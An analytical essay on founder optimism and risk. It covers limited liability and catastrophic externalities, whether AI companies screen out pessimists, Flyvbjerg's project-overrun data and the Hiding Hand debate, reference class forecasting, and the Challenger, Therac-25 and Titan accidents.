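Optimism may benefit other people even if it costs most founders money. *The Return to Independent Invention*, a 2003 paper by Åstebro, examines 1,091 inventions, of which 75 reached the market. Sixty percent of these lost money, but six returned more than 1,400 percent. Someone who had invested in all 1,091 would have earned 11.4 percent before tax. That is more than a safe investment pays, though less than the long-run return on early-stage venture funds. Customers gain too, since they can buy the inventions that work. Rivals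 can learn from those that fail, as in Bernardo and Welch's model.

Investors can tolerate this much failure partly because of limited liability, the rule that a company's shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe its remaining debts. Creditors bear the rest of the loss. If a bankrupt start-up owes $3 million and has $1 million left, its lenders, suppliers and staff lose the other $2 million. But most of them chose to deal with the company, many could charge for the risk, and none can lose more than the company owes them. Investors with many holdings are also protected, provided their companies do not all fail together.

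These protections work badly when an accident can harm people who never dealt with the company. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a project with a 90 percent chance of earning $2 billion and a 10 percent chance of causing $50 billion of damage, including the loss of the company itself. On average the project loses $3.2 billion, so nobody should want it to go ahead. But the owners' calculation depends on how much of the damage they would have to pay for and how likely they think it is.

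| Who pays for the damage | What owners expect if they put the risk at 10% (correct) | What owners expect if they put the risk at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Owners lose only the company | +$1.70 billion | +$1.97 billion |
| Owners pay for everything | −$3.20 billion | +$1.48 billion |

The owners decline the project only if they would pay for all the damage and also judge the risk correctly. Better forecasts alone would not stop owners with limited liability, who go ahead even when they judge the risk correctly, and full liability alone would not stop optimists, because they do not expect to pay.

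Compulsory insurance could supply both. An insurer that put the risk at 10 percent would charge at least $4.9 billion to cover the $49 billion that falls on outsiders. The founder would then have to drop the project, however hopeful she was, because the premium would depend on the insurer's forecast instead of hers. This works only if the insurer is calibrated and can afford to pay claims. No insurer could cover an unlimited loss, and a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to compensate.

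Holding shares in many companies reduces an investor's exposure to ordinary business risks, but not to a catastrophe that destroys the rest of the economy. If each of 20 companies has an independent 2 percent chance of causing such a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 33 percent, and an investor with shares in all 20 still faces that full risk.

### Whether AI companies filter out pessimists

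When a company could cause losses this large, it matters whose forecasts guide it. Michael Dickens, who writes about the risks of AI, argued in 2026 that AI companies keep people who are pessimistic about solving alignment out of positions of power. He knew of nobody at a leading company who put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50 percent, though he was sure some existed. He therefore thought that the people who would do the most to put safety checks in place were the least likely to be able to.

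Research on founders suggests that optimists are more likely to start businesses, and they may then prefer one another's company. In Parker's (2009) model, over-optimistic founders choose over-optimistic partners, even though mixed teams perform better. Promotion could strengthen this selection of optimists. In Goel and Thakor's (2008) model, overconfident managers take bigger risks and so are more likely to produce the outstanding result that wins the top job. Suppose a board promotes whichever of ten managers has the best result. All ten have the same average performance, but one takes risks that make her results vary twice as much. She will be promoted about 24 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if she took the same risks as everyone else.

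None of this evidence is about AI companies, and Dickens's own evidence is a personal impression of who works at them. Employees may also be reluctant to tell acquaintances that they think their employer will probably cause a disaster. Some leaders of these companies have said publicly that their systems could fail irreversibly, so the filter has not excluded everyone who sees a serious danger. Some worried people may even join because they would rather have careful developers build the technology than leave it to others, which would counteract the filter.

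The filter could also work without any company rejecting anyone, because a person who thinks a technology will probably kill everybody is unlikely to apply for a job building it. Fairer promotion would do little to change this, and a company that wanted pessimistic advice would probably have to get it from outside.

Even a strong filter would not show that the people who remain are wrong. Suppose researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe are spread evenly between 0 and 60 percent, and only those with estimates below 20 percent join a company. The average estimate will then be 10 percent among its staff and 30 percent across the field. If the true figure is 30, the staff are dangerously optimistic, but if it is 5, they are too pessimistic and outsiders even more so. But the filter makes agreement among the staff weak evidence that they are right, since people who disagreed would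 not be there. An anonymous survey that recorded people's estimates when they applied, were promoted and left would help show whether the filter exists and where it operates.

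## Records of large projects

People who plan bridges, railways and software usually have to write down their forecasts, and someone often records the results. Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer, has collected such records for more than twenty years. *How Big Things Get Done*, his 2023 book with the journalist Dan Gardner, summarises more than 16,000 projects. About 48 percent finished on budget or better, 8.5 percent finished both on budget and on time, and 0.5 percent also delivered the promised benefits.

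This is a strict standard, because a project that opens a week late fails it. If forecasters set cost, schedule and benefit targets that each had an even chance of being met, and the three outcomes were independent, only one project in eight would meet all three. One in 200 is far worse. But 48 percent of projects met their budgets, close to the half expected under that assumption, so most of the trouble must lie in schedules, benefits and the size of the cost overruns. The largest projects go over budget more often. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) reports overruns in nine in ten megaprojects, which typically cost a billion dollars or more.

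### How the database was built

*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) describes a set of 2,062 public projects from 104 countries. The researchers took figures from accounts, auditors, interviews and earlier studies, and kept only those supported by documents. They threw out about a quarter of the cost data and half of the benefit data, often because they could not tell which estimate or which year's prices a figure referred to. They divided each project's final construction cost, adjusted for inflation, by the estimate at the time of the decision to build. They mostly measured benefits in the first year of operation, for example by counting passengers on a new railway, because later figures are rarely available.

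Only 327 of the 2,062 projects had figures for both costs and benefits. If the larger collection has similar gaps, the one-in-200 result is probably based on far fewer than 16,000 projects.

Flyvbjerg and Bester think the true record is worse than their data, because well-run organisations keep better records and owners of failed projects often withhold theirs. But they acknowledge a selection effect that could produce overruns without any optimism. Suppose a bridge will cost 100, and honest engineers are equally likely to estimate 80 or 120. If the government builds only when the estimate is below 100, every bridge it builds will go 25 percent over budget, even though the estimates were right on average. This is the optimizer's curse again, so overruns alone don't prove that anyone was biased.

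The size of an overrun also depends on which estimate it is measured from. Suppose ministers approve a railway at £100 million, sign contracts at £150 million and finally pay £160 million. The overrun is 60 percent measured from the approval and 7 percent measured from the contracts. Flyvbjerg measures from the approval, because later estimates could not have influenced the decision to build. That seems right for finding out whether hopeful forecasts lead people to start projects. It is less fair to the builders, because ministers may have added two stations after the approval. Flyvbjerg and Bester would answer that such additions are so common that planners should allow for them.

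Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins (2023), in *A Test of Hirschman’s Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects*, report that Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui accused Flyvbjerg and colleagues of cherry-picking the data for an influential 2002 study. Love and others also argued that planners can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. Flyvbjerg in turn has dismissed some rival studies for mixing incompatible baselines and leaving out extreme cases.

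### Rare but enormous overruns

Extreme cases can account for much of the average cost overrun, so leaving them out would be a serious mistake. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, compared estimated and final costs for 4,677 information technology projects. The median project finished on budget, but on average projects cost 1.8 times their estimates. The worst was a small software customisation budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

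Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the overruns roughly followed a power law. Each doubling of the ratio of cost to estimate reduces the number of projects at least that bad by the same proportion. In the fitted curve, the chance that one of these projects costs more than x times its estimate is (x/2)^−1.3. Of 1,000 such projects, about 406 would cost more than four times the estimate, 165 more than eight times, and 50 more than twenty times. Statisticians call this a fat tail, in contrast to the thin tail of human height, where many men are over six feet tall but none is twelve feet tall.

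With a fat tail, the worst overrun so far is a poor guide to the next record. Suppose a company has finished 99 similar projects, and the worst cost ten times its estimate. Whether the tail is fat or thin, the chance that the next project will be even worse is one in 100. If it is worse, a thin tail means it would probably be only slightly worse than the old record. Under this power law, it would have an even chance of costing more than 17 times its estimate, and the average would be about 43 times. A company that set aside enough money to cover a repeat of its worst overrun could still be badly short.

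The power law cannot hold for unlimited overruns, because sponsors eventually run out of money or patience. The researchers also left out cancelled projects, which probably included some of the worst. A small project can exceed its budget many times over without ruining a large company, but a large IT project can ruin one. Flyvbjerg and colleagues partly blame such projects for the bankruptcies of the American retailer Kmart and the British company Auto Windscreens.

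They suggest that such overruns happen because the parts of a computer system depend on one another. They simulated a system of 300 components, giving one random component an overrun and letting it spread to any others that depended on it. About half the components had no such links, but one had 75. Over 5,000 runs, the total overruns had a fat tail like the real ones. The simulation shows that links between components could produce this pattern, but doesn't establish that they caused the real overruns. If they did, an engineer could forecast nearly every part of a system well and still be badly wrong about the whole.

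### The case for not knowing

The development economist Albert Hirschman thought that ignorance of such troubles was often useful. In *The Principle of the Hiding Hand*, Hirschman (1967) describes a paper mill that opened in 1953 at Karnaphuli, in what was then East Pakistan, to make pulp from local bamboo. Several years later the bamboo flowered, which happens only once every 50 to 70 years, and then died. The managers imported pulp for a while, then arranged to collect bamboo from villages across the province, cut other timber, and began testing faster-growing plants. Hirschman thought that planners who had foreseen all the difficulties of such projects would probably never have started them.

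Hirschman explained this by two errors that cancel out. Creativity always comes as a surprise, so people underestimate how well they will solve problems and refuse tasks they could manage. If they also underestimate the problems, they accept those tasks, get into trouble and find creative solutions. He called this the Hiding Hand, because it hides difficulties from people for their own good.

Suppose a mill will earn 100 and its planned costs are 80. Troubles outside the plan will add 50 to the costs and solutions found along the way will save 40, so the mill will gain 10. A planner who foresees the troubles but not the solutions expects to lose 30 and doesn't build. A planner who foresees neither expects to gain 20 and builds, but so does a planner who foresees both and expects to gain 10. Ignorance of the troubles therefore helps only people who underrate their own ingenuity. If the solutions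 saved only 10, the mill would lose 20, and the planner who foresaw neither would still build it.

Hirschman's argument is probably the strongest case that ignorance of obstacles is useful. Unlike the usual founder's defence, it implies that a mistaken forecast can help when people are deciding whether to start a project. Hirschman also recognised that such forecasts distort which projects people choose. The difficulties of factories are easy to miss because factories look as if they would work anywhere, whereas the difficulties of farming and education are obvious from the start.

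### Testing the Hiding Hand

Hirschman based his argument on 11 projects. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested it on the set of 2,062 projects. They reasoned that if he was right, benefits should usually exceed their forecasts by a larger proportion than costs do. Costs averaged 1.39 times their estimates, and benefits averaged 0.9 times theirs. With errors of that size, a project that planners expected to return £1.50 for every pound spent would return about 97 pence.

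Of the 327 projects with both figures, 22 percent fitted Hirschman's account by this test and 78 percent did not.

| Type of project | Average cost, relative to estimate | Average benefit, relative to estimate | Share that fits Hirschman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 1.96 | 0.89 | 18% |
| Rail | 1.40 | 0.66 | 17% |
| Bridges | 1.32 | 0.96 | 38% |
| Roads | 1.24 | 0.96 | 25% |
| All eight types | 1.39 | 0.90 | 22% |

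Denmark's Great Belt bridge cost 45 percent more than planned, but its benefits were 90 percent higher than forecast. If planners had expected it only to break even, its benefits would have exceeded its cost by 31 percent. The railway tunnel under the same strait did much worse, and Flyvbjerg lists it among projects that never became viable.

The 78 percent includes every project whose benefits, as a share of their forecast, were no higher than its costs as a share of theirs. A road that delivered everything promised but went 1 percent over budget therefore counts against Hirschman. The test counts in his favor a road that cost 90 percent of its estimate and delivered 95 percent of its forecast benefits, although its builders may have had no difficulties to overcome. It also does not show whether a project was worth building, or whether its planners would have refused it if they had known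 more.

Flyvbjerg, in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, also reported a test of the Hiding Hand principle, and three scholars replied in 2018. Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, calls the test a straw man because it ignores problem-solving, unintended effects, and costs and benefits over a project's whole life. He examined 161 projects funded by the World Bank, looking for the Hiding Hand among those that failed in project management terms but eventually succeeded, and for the planning fallacy among those that failed in both respects. The first group made up 13 percent of projects and the second about 3 percent, so the Hiding Hand was about four times as common.

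Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, objects that Ika's data are only impressions. World Bank supervisors rated a project they remembered on seven-point scales, and people tend to remember results as better than they were. Ika also counted ratings of 1 to 3 as failure and 4 to 7 as success, which favours success. But that division cannot fully explain the four-to-one ratio between the groups. If the supervisors had rated management and final success at random, about 24 percent of projects would have fallen in the first group and 18 percent in the second. Biased memory is a more plausible explanation, and supervisors may also have preferred to recall projects that went well. Even on Ika's figures, most projects belonged to neither group, so the Hiding Hand was not typical.

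Room (2018) raises a different objection in *The Hiding Hand*. According to Flyvbjerg, Room accepts that Hirschman had too little evidence but thinks the test leaves out a project's wider effects on development. Hirschman described an irrigation scheme in Peru that suffered long delays, during which officials changed their plans and made it a model for dividing land among small farmers. Counting the water delivered in the first year would miss that effect. Flyvbjerg replies that wider effects, where they exist, typically add 10 to 20 percent to a project's benefits. Adding 20 percent would raise the average benefit only from 0.9 to 1.08 times the estimate, while costs averaged 1.39 times their estimate. But the 10 to 20 percent range comes from a review that took transport as its example, and a land reform might have much larger effects.

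According to Flyvbjerg, the third critic, Philipp Lepenies, denied that the Hiding Hand was a testable theory and cited the paper mill as a success. Flyvbjerg answers that Hirschman said people "typically" behave this way, which is a claim about frequency. He also points out that Ika, who opposed him in the debate, considered the mill a disastrous failure in the end, though Hirschman wrote about it too soon to know this.

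Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins tried to answer the objection about first-year benefits by valuing each of 43 hydroelectric dams, which the World Bank helped to finance, at what it would have cost to produce the same electricity from fossil fuels over 40 years. Costs averaged 1.52 times the estimate and benefits 1.89 times, the reverse of Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's result for dams. Twenty-three dams went more than 10 percent over budget. Fourteen of these were still worth building and nine were not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Higher benefits also do not always reflect ingenuity, since a rise in the price of oil makes a dam more valuable even if its managers have solved no problems.

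| Test | Counted for the Hiding Hand | Counted against it |
|---|---|---|
| Flyvbjerg and Sunstein, 327 projects | Benefits beat forecasts by more than costs did: 22% | All other projects: 78% |
| Ika, 161 projects | Poor management, successful result: 13% | Poor management, unsuccessful result: 3% |
| Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, 43 dams | Well over budget, worth building: 33% | Well over budget, not worth building: 21% |

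Flyvbjerg and Sunstein have the best evidence on forecasting errors, and Ika's evidence shows what supervisors think of their projects. The study of dams comes closest to testing whether the projects were worthwhile, but it is small and covers one lender with relatively careful appraisals. Some projects do seem to benefit from the Hiding Hand, though probably a minority, and none of the studies gives a founder a way to tell in advance whether hers will be one of them.

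### Time to repair the mistake

Each of Hirschman's successes depended on people having time to repair the mistake. When the bamboo died, the mill was still standing, its owners could pay for imported pulp, and its staff had years to look for alternatives. Most failures in Flyvbjerg's database also left time for repair. The Channel Tunnel cost 80 percent more to build than planned and earned about half the expected revenue. Investors lost a great deal of money, but trains still run through the tunnel.

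Hirschman went further and argued that difficulties should not appear too early, because people must first be "caught", having committed so much money and prestige that they will do anything to save the project. He compared two British colonial schemes in East Africa that ran into similar financial trouble. Officials abandoned a scheme for growing groundnuts after a few years. The other scheme, a hydroelectric station at Owen Falls in Uganda, had too few customers at first, so its managers built transmission lines to find more in Kenya and elsewhere. Hirschman admitted that the station's survival did not prove that building it was a good idea.

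This advice is dangerous when the first sign of trouble may be the failure itself. Engineers may have months to find a creative fix for a fault that appears on a test stand, but they have no time if it appears seconds after a rocket leaves the ground. That extra time is why the test in the launch example was worth paying for.

The Hiding Hand could still help before an irreversible step. Engineers who underestimate how hard a rocket is to build can solve many unexpected problems while it is on the ground. But by the time it is ready, they will also be caught, in Hirschman's sense, by the money and prestige that kept them working. That will make it harder to cancel the launch, just as the Canadian inventors spent more when they had already spent a lot. A company that relied on the Hiding Hand to start a project would therefore do well to let someone with less at stake decide whether to launch.

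Flyvbjerg and Sunstein note that Hirschman quoted Nietzsche's maxim, "That which does not destroy me, makes me stronger". The maxim does not cover people whom a failure does destroy.

### Honest optimism and deliberate underestimates

A low estimate may be strategic misrepresentation, the deliberate misstatement of costs or benefits to win approval, rather than anyone's real belief. In Flyvbjerg (2021), *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, a consultant recalls asking an engineer why cost estimates were always too low. The engineer replied that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". The architect Jean Nouvel said that in three out of four cases in France, the first budget is the sum that politicians could get approved and has no technical basis.

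Hirschman described a milder version, in which promoters of river schemes in Brazil, India and elsewhere presented them as copies of the Tennessee Valley Authority in the United States, although each faced very different problems. He regretted this, but thought it might sometimes be necessary to get a good project accepted. His argument for useful ignorance can therefore also be used to excuse people who know about the difficulties and hide them from those who will pay for the project.

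Honest optimism and deception are hard to tell apart in project records because both produce low cost estimates and high benefit estimates. Flyvbjerg once argued that decades of steady overruns pointed to deception, since honest experts would have learned from their mistakes. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo disagreed in 2003, arguing that experts do not reliably learn from their own or other people's mistakes. The experiments on students' deadlines support them. Flyvbjerg and Kahneman later agreed that both honest bias and deception distort estimates. They expected bias to dominate when little is at stake, and deception to matter more when a minister or chief executive is determined to have a project.

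That seems sensible, but a large project could still go over budget because of either, or because of the selection effect in the bridge example. To tell them apart, an investigator needs evidence of what the forecasters privately believed, such as internal estimates that differ from published ones. Prosecutors sometimes find such evidence. Flyvbjerg and Bester cite executives who pleaded guilty to fraud after misleading investors about the cost and completion date of two nuclear reactors in South Carolina.

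This difference matters for judging the defence of optimism, because an official who privately expects a railway to cost £160 million but announces £100 million is not motivated by a false belief. She may even prepare privately for the real cost, which an honest optimist would not do. The remedies also differ. Better information helps an honest forecaster, but a dishonest one already has it and needs a reason to reveal it, such as an independent audit or a penalty for misleading forecasts. People who rely on the forecast need protection in both cases, because the published number is equally wrong.

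### Forecasting from a reference class

Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. In 2004 the British transport department began using a version that Flyvbjerg had helped to develop. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes its first recorded use, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added 25 percent for contingencies and optimism, which made about £320 million. Consultants checked this figure in three steps:

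1. They placed the tram in a class of past projects. The department had grouped light rail with metros and other railways, because their risks of going over budget were statistically similar.
2. They looked up how far those projects had exceeded their estimates. Half had gone over by no more than 40 percent, and four-fifths by no more than 57 percent.
3. They applied those percentages to the new project. An even chance of staying within budget required £255 million × 1.40, or £357 million. An 80 percent chance required £255 million × 1.57, or about £400 million.

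The promoter's £320 million therefore had less than an even chance of being enough. The consultants thought their own figures were probably too low as well, because the plans were at an early stage.

How safe a budget should be depends on how many projects the sponsor has. A ministry paying for fifty railways could accept an even chance of staying within budget on each, since savings on some would help pay for others. A city building a single tram line should budget for an 80 percent chance. One project in five would still exceed that larger budget, and the calculation does not show by how much. If overruns have a fat tail, their size could matter more than the choice between £357 million and £400 million.

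Flyvbjerg and Bester cite eight independent studies in support of the method's accuracy. One compared it with other techniques on real projects and found it the best for both cost and time. Britain and Denmark have made it compulsory for some public projects. But fewer overruns would not show that it works, because any increase in budgets makes them easier to meet. A better test is calibration, which means checking whether about 80 percent of projects stay within budgets set to have an 80 percent chance of being enough. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that contractors may spend a larger reserve because it is there, so he recommends tight contracts alongside the higher budgets.

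Correcting only the costs can also lead planners to reject good projects, as Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins point out, and their averages show how this could happen. Suppose planners expect a dam to return 1.3 times its cost. If they raise the cost estimate by 52 percent and leave the benefits alone, the expected return falls to 0.86 and they reject the dam. But if the cost rose by that much and the benefits were 1.89 times the forecast, the dam would have returned 1.62 times its cost.

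A good outside forecast also does little for people who ignore it. Kahneman's team, which was writing a school curriculum in Israel, expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Someone asked the team's expert how long similar groups had taken. He recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished after eight years, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

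### Projects with no obvious precedent

The expert could answer because other teams had written curricula. A reference class must be large enough to give reliable percentages, and its projects must be similar enough to the planned one for those percentages to apply. These aims conflict when a project is new. Suppose a city plans a £100 million driverless railway that depends on unfamiliar software. The 57 percent addition for rail gives a budget of £157 million, but if planners treat it as an IT project, the British guidance allows additions of up to 200 percent, for a budget of up to £300 million. A promoter who wants approval will probably call it a railway, so the choice of class can reintroduce the bias that the method was meant to remove. An outside reviewer could reduce this danger by choosing the class or by publishing the result for each plausible one.

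Planners also exaggerate how new their projects are. Flyvbjerg calls this uniqueness bias and thinks it stops them learning from other projects. A city's first metro is new to the city, but engineers elsewhere have built many. Flyvbjerg argues that most projects are new to the people in charge but use familiar technology, and that the outside view is especially useful for them. He accepts that the outside view is harder to apply to unfamiliar technology and may miss outcomes that have never happened before.

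When part of a project really is new, planners can separate it from the rest. A company designing a reactor around an untested material can use past projects to forecast the construction and licensing, but not whether or when the material will work. For that part, the most useful figure would be the share of similar research efforts that never succeeded, like the 40 percent of curriculum teams that gave up. That figure is also likely to be the hardest to find, because researchers seldom keep records of what they abandoned.

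## Accident investigations and programmes built on caution

After a fatal accident, investigators can obtain private documents and question witnesses under oath. They often learn what people believed before the failure and who disagreed, which the records of large projects seldom show.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters, letting hot gas escape. The flight was the programme's 25th, and NASA had not lost a shuttle on the first 24.

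*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident, compared NASA estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

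NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two orbiters, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003. The chance of losing two or more in that many flights is 39 percent if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it is 1 in 100,000.

The managers could not have known the final record in 1986, and their estimate was consistent with 24 safe flights in a row. But that run gave the estimate little support, because it would happen 79 percent of the time even if the risk were 1 in 100 per flight. Other rockets provided better evidence. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring the figure slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets had carried no crew. For a crewed vehicle, they wrote,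 the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

NASA also treated damage that a shuttle had survived as evidence of safety. Hot gas had eroded O-rings on several earlier flights, although the designers had intended no erosion. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. Because a ring in an experiment had failed only when cut to the full radius, officials said there was a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack. Nobody understood why the erosion varied between flights, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one.

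Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, objected the night before the launch because freezing weather was forecast. They recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. The discussion focused on flights with damaged O-rings, some of which had taken place in warm weather, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The engineers could have made a stronger case by including the flights without damage, as the commission later did. O-rings were damaged on three of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or warmer, and on all four at 63°F or colder. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with damage would include all four of the coldest would have been about 1 in 300.

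Optimism did its harm here in the choice of whether to fly, but NASA faced that choice again before every flight, in the middle of years of work. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that nobody at NASA knowingly gambled with the crew. In her account, engineers and managers followed the agency's procedures and accepted slightly more damage as normal each time, and Thiokol's engineers took part in this until the night before the launch. If she is right, the contrast between realistic engineers and deluded managers is too simple. Feynman's figures for the shuttle's main engines also show that engineers disagreed widely with one another.

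| Who made the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a mission to fail | Chance of no such failure in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 | 64% |
| Independent consultant | 1 or 2 in 100 | 26% or 7% |

The main engines never destroyed a shuttle in the programme's 135 flights. This is some evidence against the consultant's higher figure, though NASA improved the engines after 1986. It does little to show which of the other three estimates is most accurate, so even a complete flight record may not settle a dispute about small risks.

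Feynman suggested that the managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect its funding, or may have believed their figure and been badly out of touch with their engineers. He did not choose between these explanations. Neither suggests that the low risk figure made people work better. In the precaution model, someone who underestimates a hazard a thousandfold takes a thousandth of the right precautions.

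Feynman found a much healthier attitude among the people who checked the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested each new version as a suspicious customer would and treated any error as serious, though it had found only about six. Managers had recently suggested cutting these expensive tests, apparently because the software had done so well, and Feynman urged NASA to refuse.

NASA did not keep the lesson about damage. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return because a piece of insulating foam had pierced its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat the strikes mainly as a maintenance problem.

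### Therac-25

People accepted a fault in the shuttle because it had not yet killed anyone. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) kept operating its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine after injuries because it could not find the fault. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries. Earlier models had hardware that physically prevented dangerous settings, but AECL left much of that work to software in the Therac-25.

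In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL assumed that testing had dealt with programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out of the analysis. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, and the probability that it would select the wrong type of treatment at 4 in a billion. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number. If the first number applied to each treatment, a clinic that treated 30 patients a day could expect one such mistake in about nine million years.

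These figures seem to have affected how AECL responded to injuries. After the first overdose, in Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could have caused it, and AECL's engineers said it could not. After the second, in Ontario, they failed to reproduce the problem and guessed that a faulty switch had caused it. AECL redesigned the part and announced that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer, although it had never confirmed that the switch was the cause. Leveson and Turner report that a machine in Yakima, Washington, received this modification in September 1985 and injured a patient in December. AECL told the hospital that the machine could not have caused the injury.

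In March 1986 a machine in Tyler, Texas, overdosed a patient. Engineers examined it and found nothing wrong, so the hospital put it back into use, and it overdosed another patient within days. The hospital's physicist and the machine's operator then worked out that if an operator corrected a typing mistake within about eight seconds, the machine could fail to register the correction and fire the beam with the wrong settings. AECL's first remedy was to tell hospitals to remove the key that operators used for such corrections. In January 1987 the Yakima machine overdosed a second patient because of a different error. A counter sometimes returned to zero, and the software then skipped a safety check.

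Each time, AECL treated the latest explanation as the whole problem and kept its general trust in the software. That trust influenced its decisions to remove the hardware protection and, later, to return machines to service. It also seems to have reduced the effort put into finding faults, since engineers who put the chance of a software fault at 1 in 100 billion have almost no reason to look for one. Bénabou and Tirole describe the same effect in a student who expects to pass and so studies too little.

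The evidence about AECL's reasoning is incomplete. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so little information exists about how the company developed and managed the software. The case is also unusual because it involved coding errors. Leveson and Turner note that most computer-related accidents come from situations the designers left out of their requirements. More careful programming would not prevent those accidents.

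### Titan

Investigators had far better evidence about the submersible Titan, which imploded on 18 June 2023 on its way to the wreck of the Titanic. All five people aboard died, including the pilot, Stockton Rush, chief executive of OceanGate, the company that built and operated Titan. Three official bodies have since published long reports.

The Titanic lies about 3,840 metres down. Hulls for such depths are usually spheres of steel or titanium. Rush chose a carbon fibre cylinder with titanium ends because it would be lighter, carry more people and not need a specially built ship. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) compares OceanGate's calculations with tests of one-third scale models.

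| Model | Depth at which analysts expected the hull to implode | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First design, after replacement of its failed end domes | 13,200 m | Imploded at about 4,200 m |
| Second design, first model | 7,500 m | Imploded at 2,800 m |
| Second design, second model | 7,500 m | Test stopped at 2,500 m, with the model about to fail |

OceanGate attributed the later failures to wrinkles in the carbon fibre. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* (which gives somewhat greater depths for the second design), the company and its contractor thought that the models' small diameter had made the wrinkles unusually severe. They may have been right, but that left OceanGate with no useful test results for its design. The company changed its manufacturing method and built a full-size hull without first testing a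 model made in the new way. It then put the hull through four pressure tests at around the depth of the wreck, which showed that the hull could survive the pressure but gave little idea of how many times. The Canadian investigators say that normal practice would be hundreds of such cycles, and possibly thousands.

OceanGate first planned to have an independent classification society certify Titan. It dropped the plan in 2018, and Rush told a colleague in the industry that certification was "too expensive" and "not doable". That January, the company's director of marine operations reported visible flaws in the first full-size hull and argued for more testing before anyone dived in it. OceanGate fired him four days after a meeting about his report. According to the US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), more than 20 submersible specialists then signed a letter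 urging Rush to follow established safety practice.

In December 2018 Rush took the first hull down to 3,939 metres alone. The company announced that the dive "completely" validated its engineering, although the sensors had recorded 153 acoustic events. The following April, a submarine owner who had joined a dive heard noises like gunshots and warned Rush by email that part of the hull might be breaking down. In May a pilot found a crack, which turned out to be about four feet long. The director of engineering refused to approve the hull for the Titanic, and OceanGate cancelled that year's expedition and dismissed him soon afterwards. His refusal probably prevented a disaster in 2019, which is evidence that one person with the authority to say no can make a difference. The post was vacant by the 2023 season, and the US Coast Guard concluded that Rush had left it vacant so that no one could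 stop the expedition.

Since nobody knew how long the second hull would last, Rush relied on sensors to warn that it was failing. If they detected 50 sounds of breaking fibres during a dive, the pilot had to return to the surface. But surfacing and getting everyone out could take three and a half hours, and OceanGate had never established that the sensors would give that much warning. In July 2022 people inside Titan heard a loud bang as it returned from the wreck. After looking at the sensor data, Rush told his director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens". The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that layers of the hull had probably separated and that OceanGate should have retired the hull at once. Titan made three more deep dives that month.

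The second hull reached the depth of the Titanic 13 times before it failed. A hull with a 10 percent chance of imploding on each dive would survive 13 dives about a quarter of the time. The real hull was probably accumulating damage, so its early successes were even weaker evidence that later dives would be safe.

Rush is a difficult case for anyone who defends optimism on the grounds that it helps founders persevere. He persevered through a scrapped hull, three postponed expeditions and a severe shortage of money, and he advanced OceanGate $1.85 million in its last year. But because the project was unsafe, his perseverance put more people in a damaged hull. He did not take the risk only because others would bear it, since he was the pilot and had as much to lose as any of his passengers.

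The company also misled people. The Coast Guard found that it counted 49 dives by the scrapped hull in Titan's total, and that it hid the damage from customers when it explained why it had cancelled the 2019 expedition. The part of the Coast Guard report reprinted in Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan* describes a contractor who raised safety concerns after the loud bang. A director told her that she did not have an "explorer mindset", and OceanGate sent her home early. When a company treats doubt as a character flaw, people will voice it less, whatever the founder sincerely believes.

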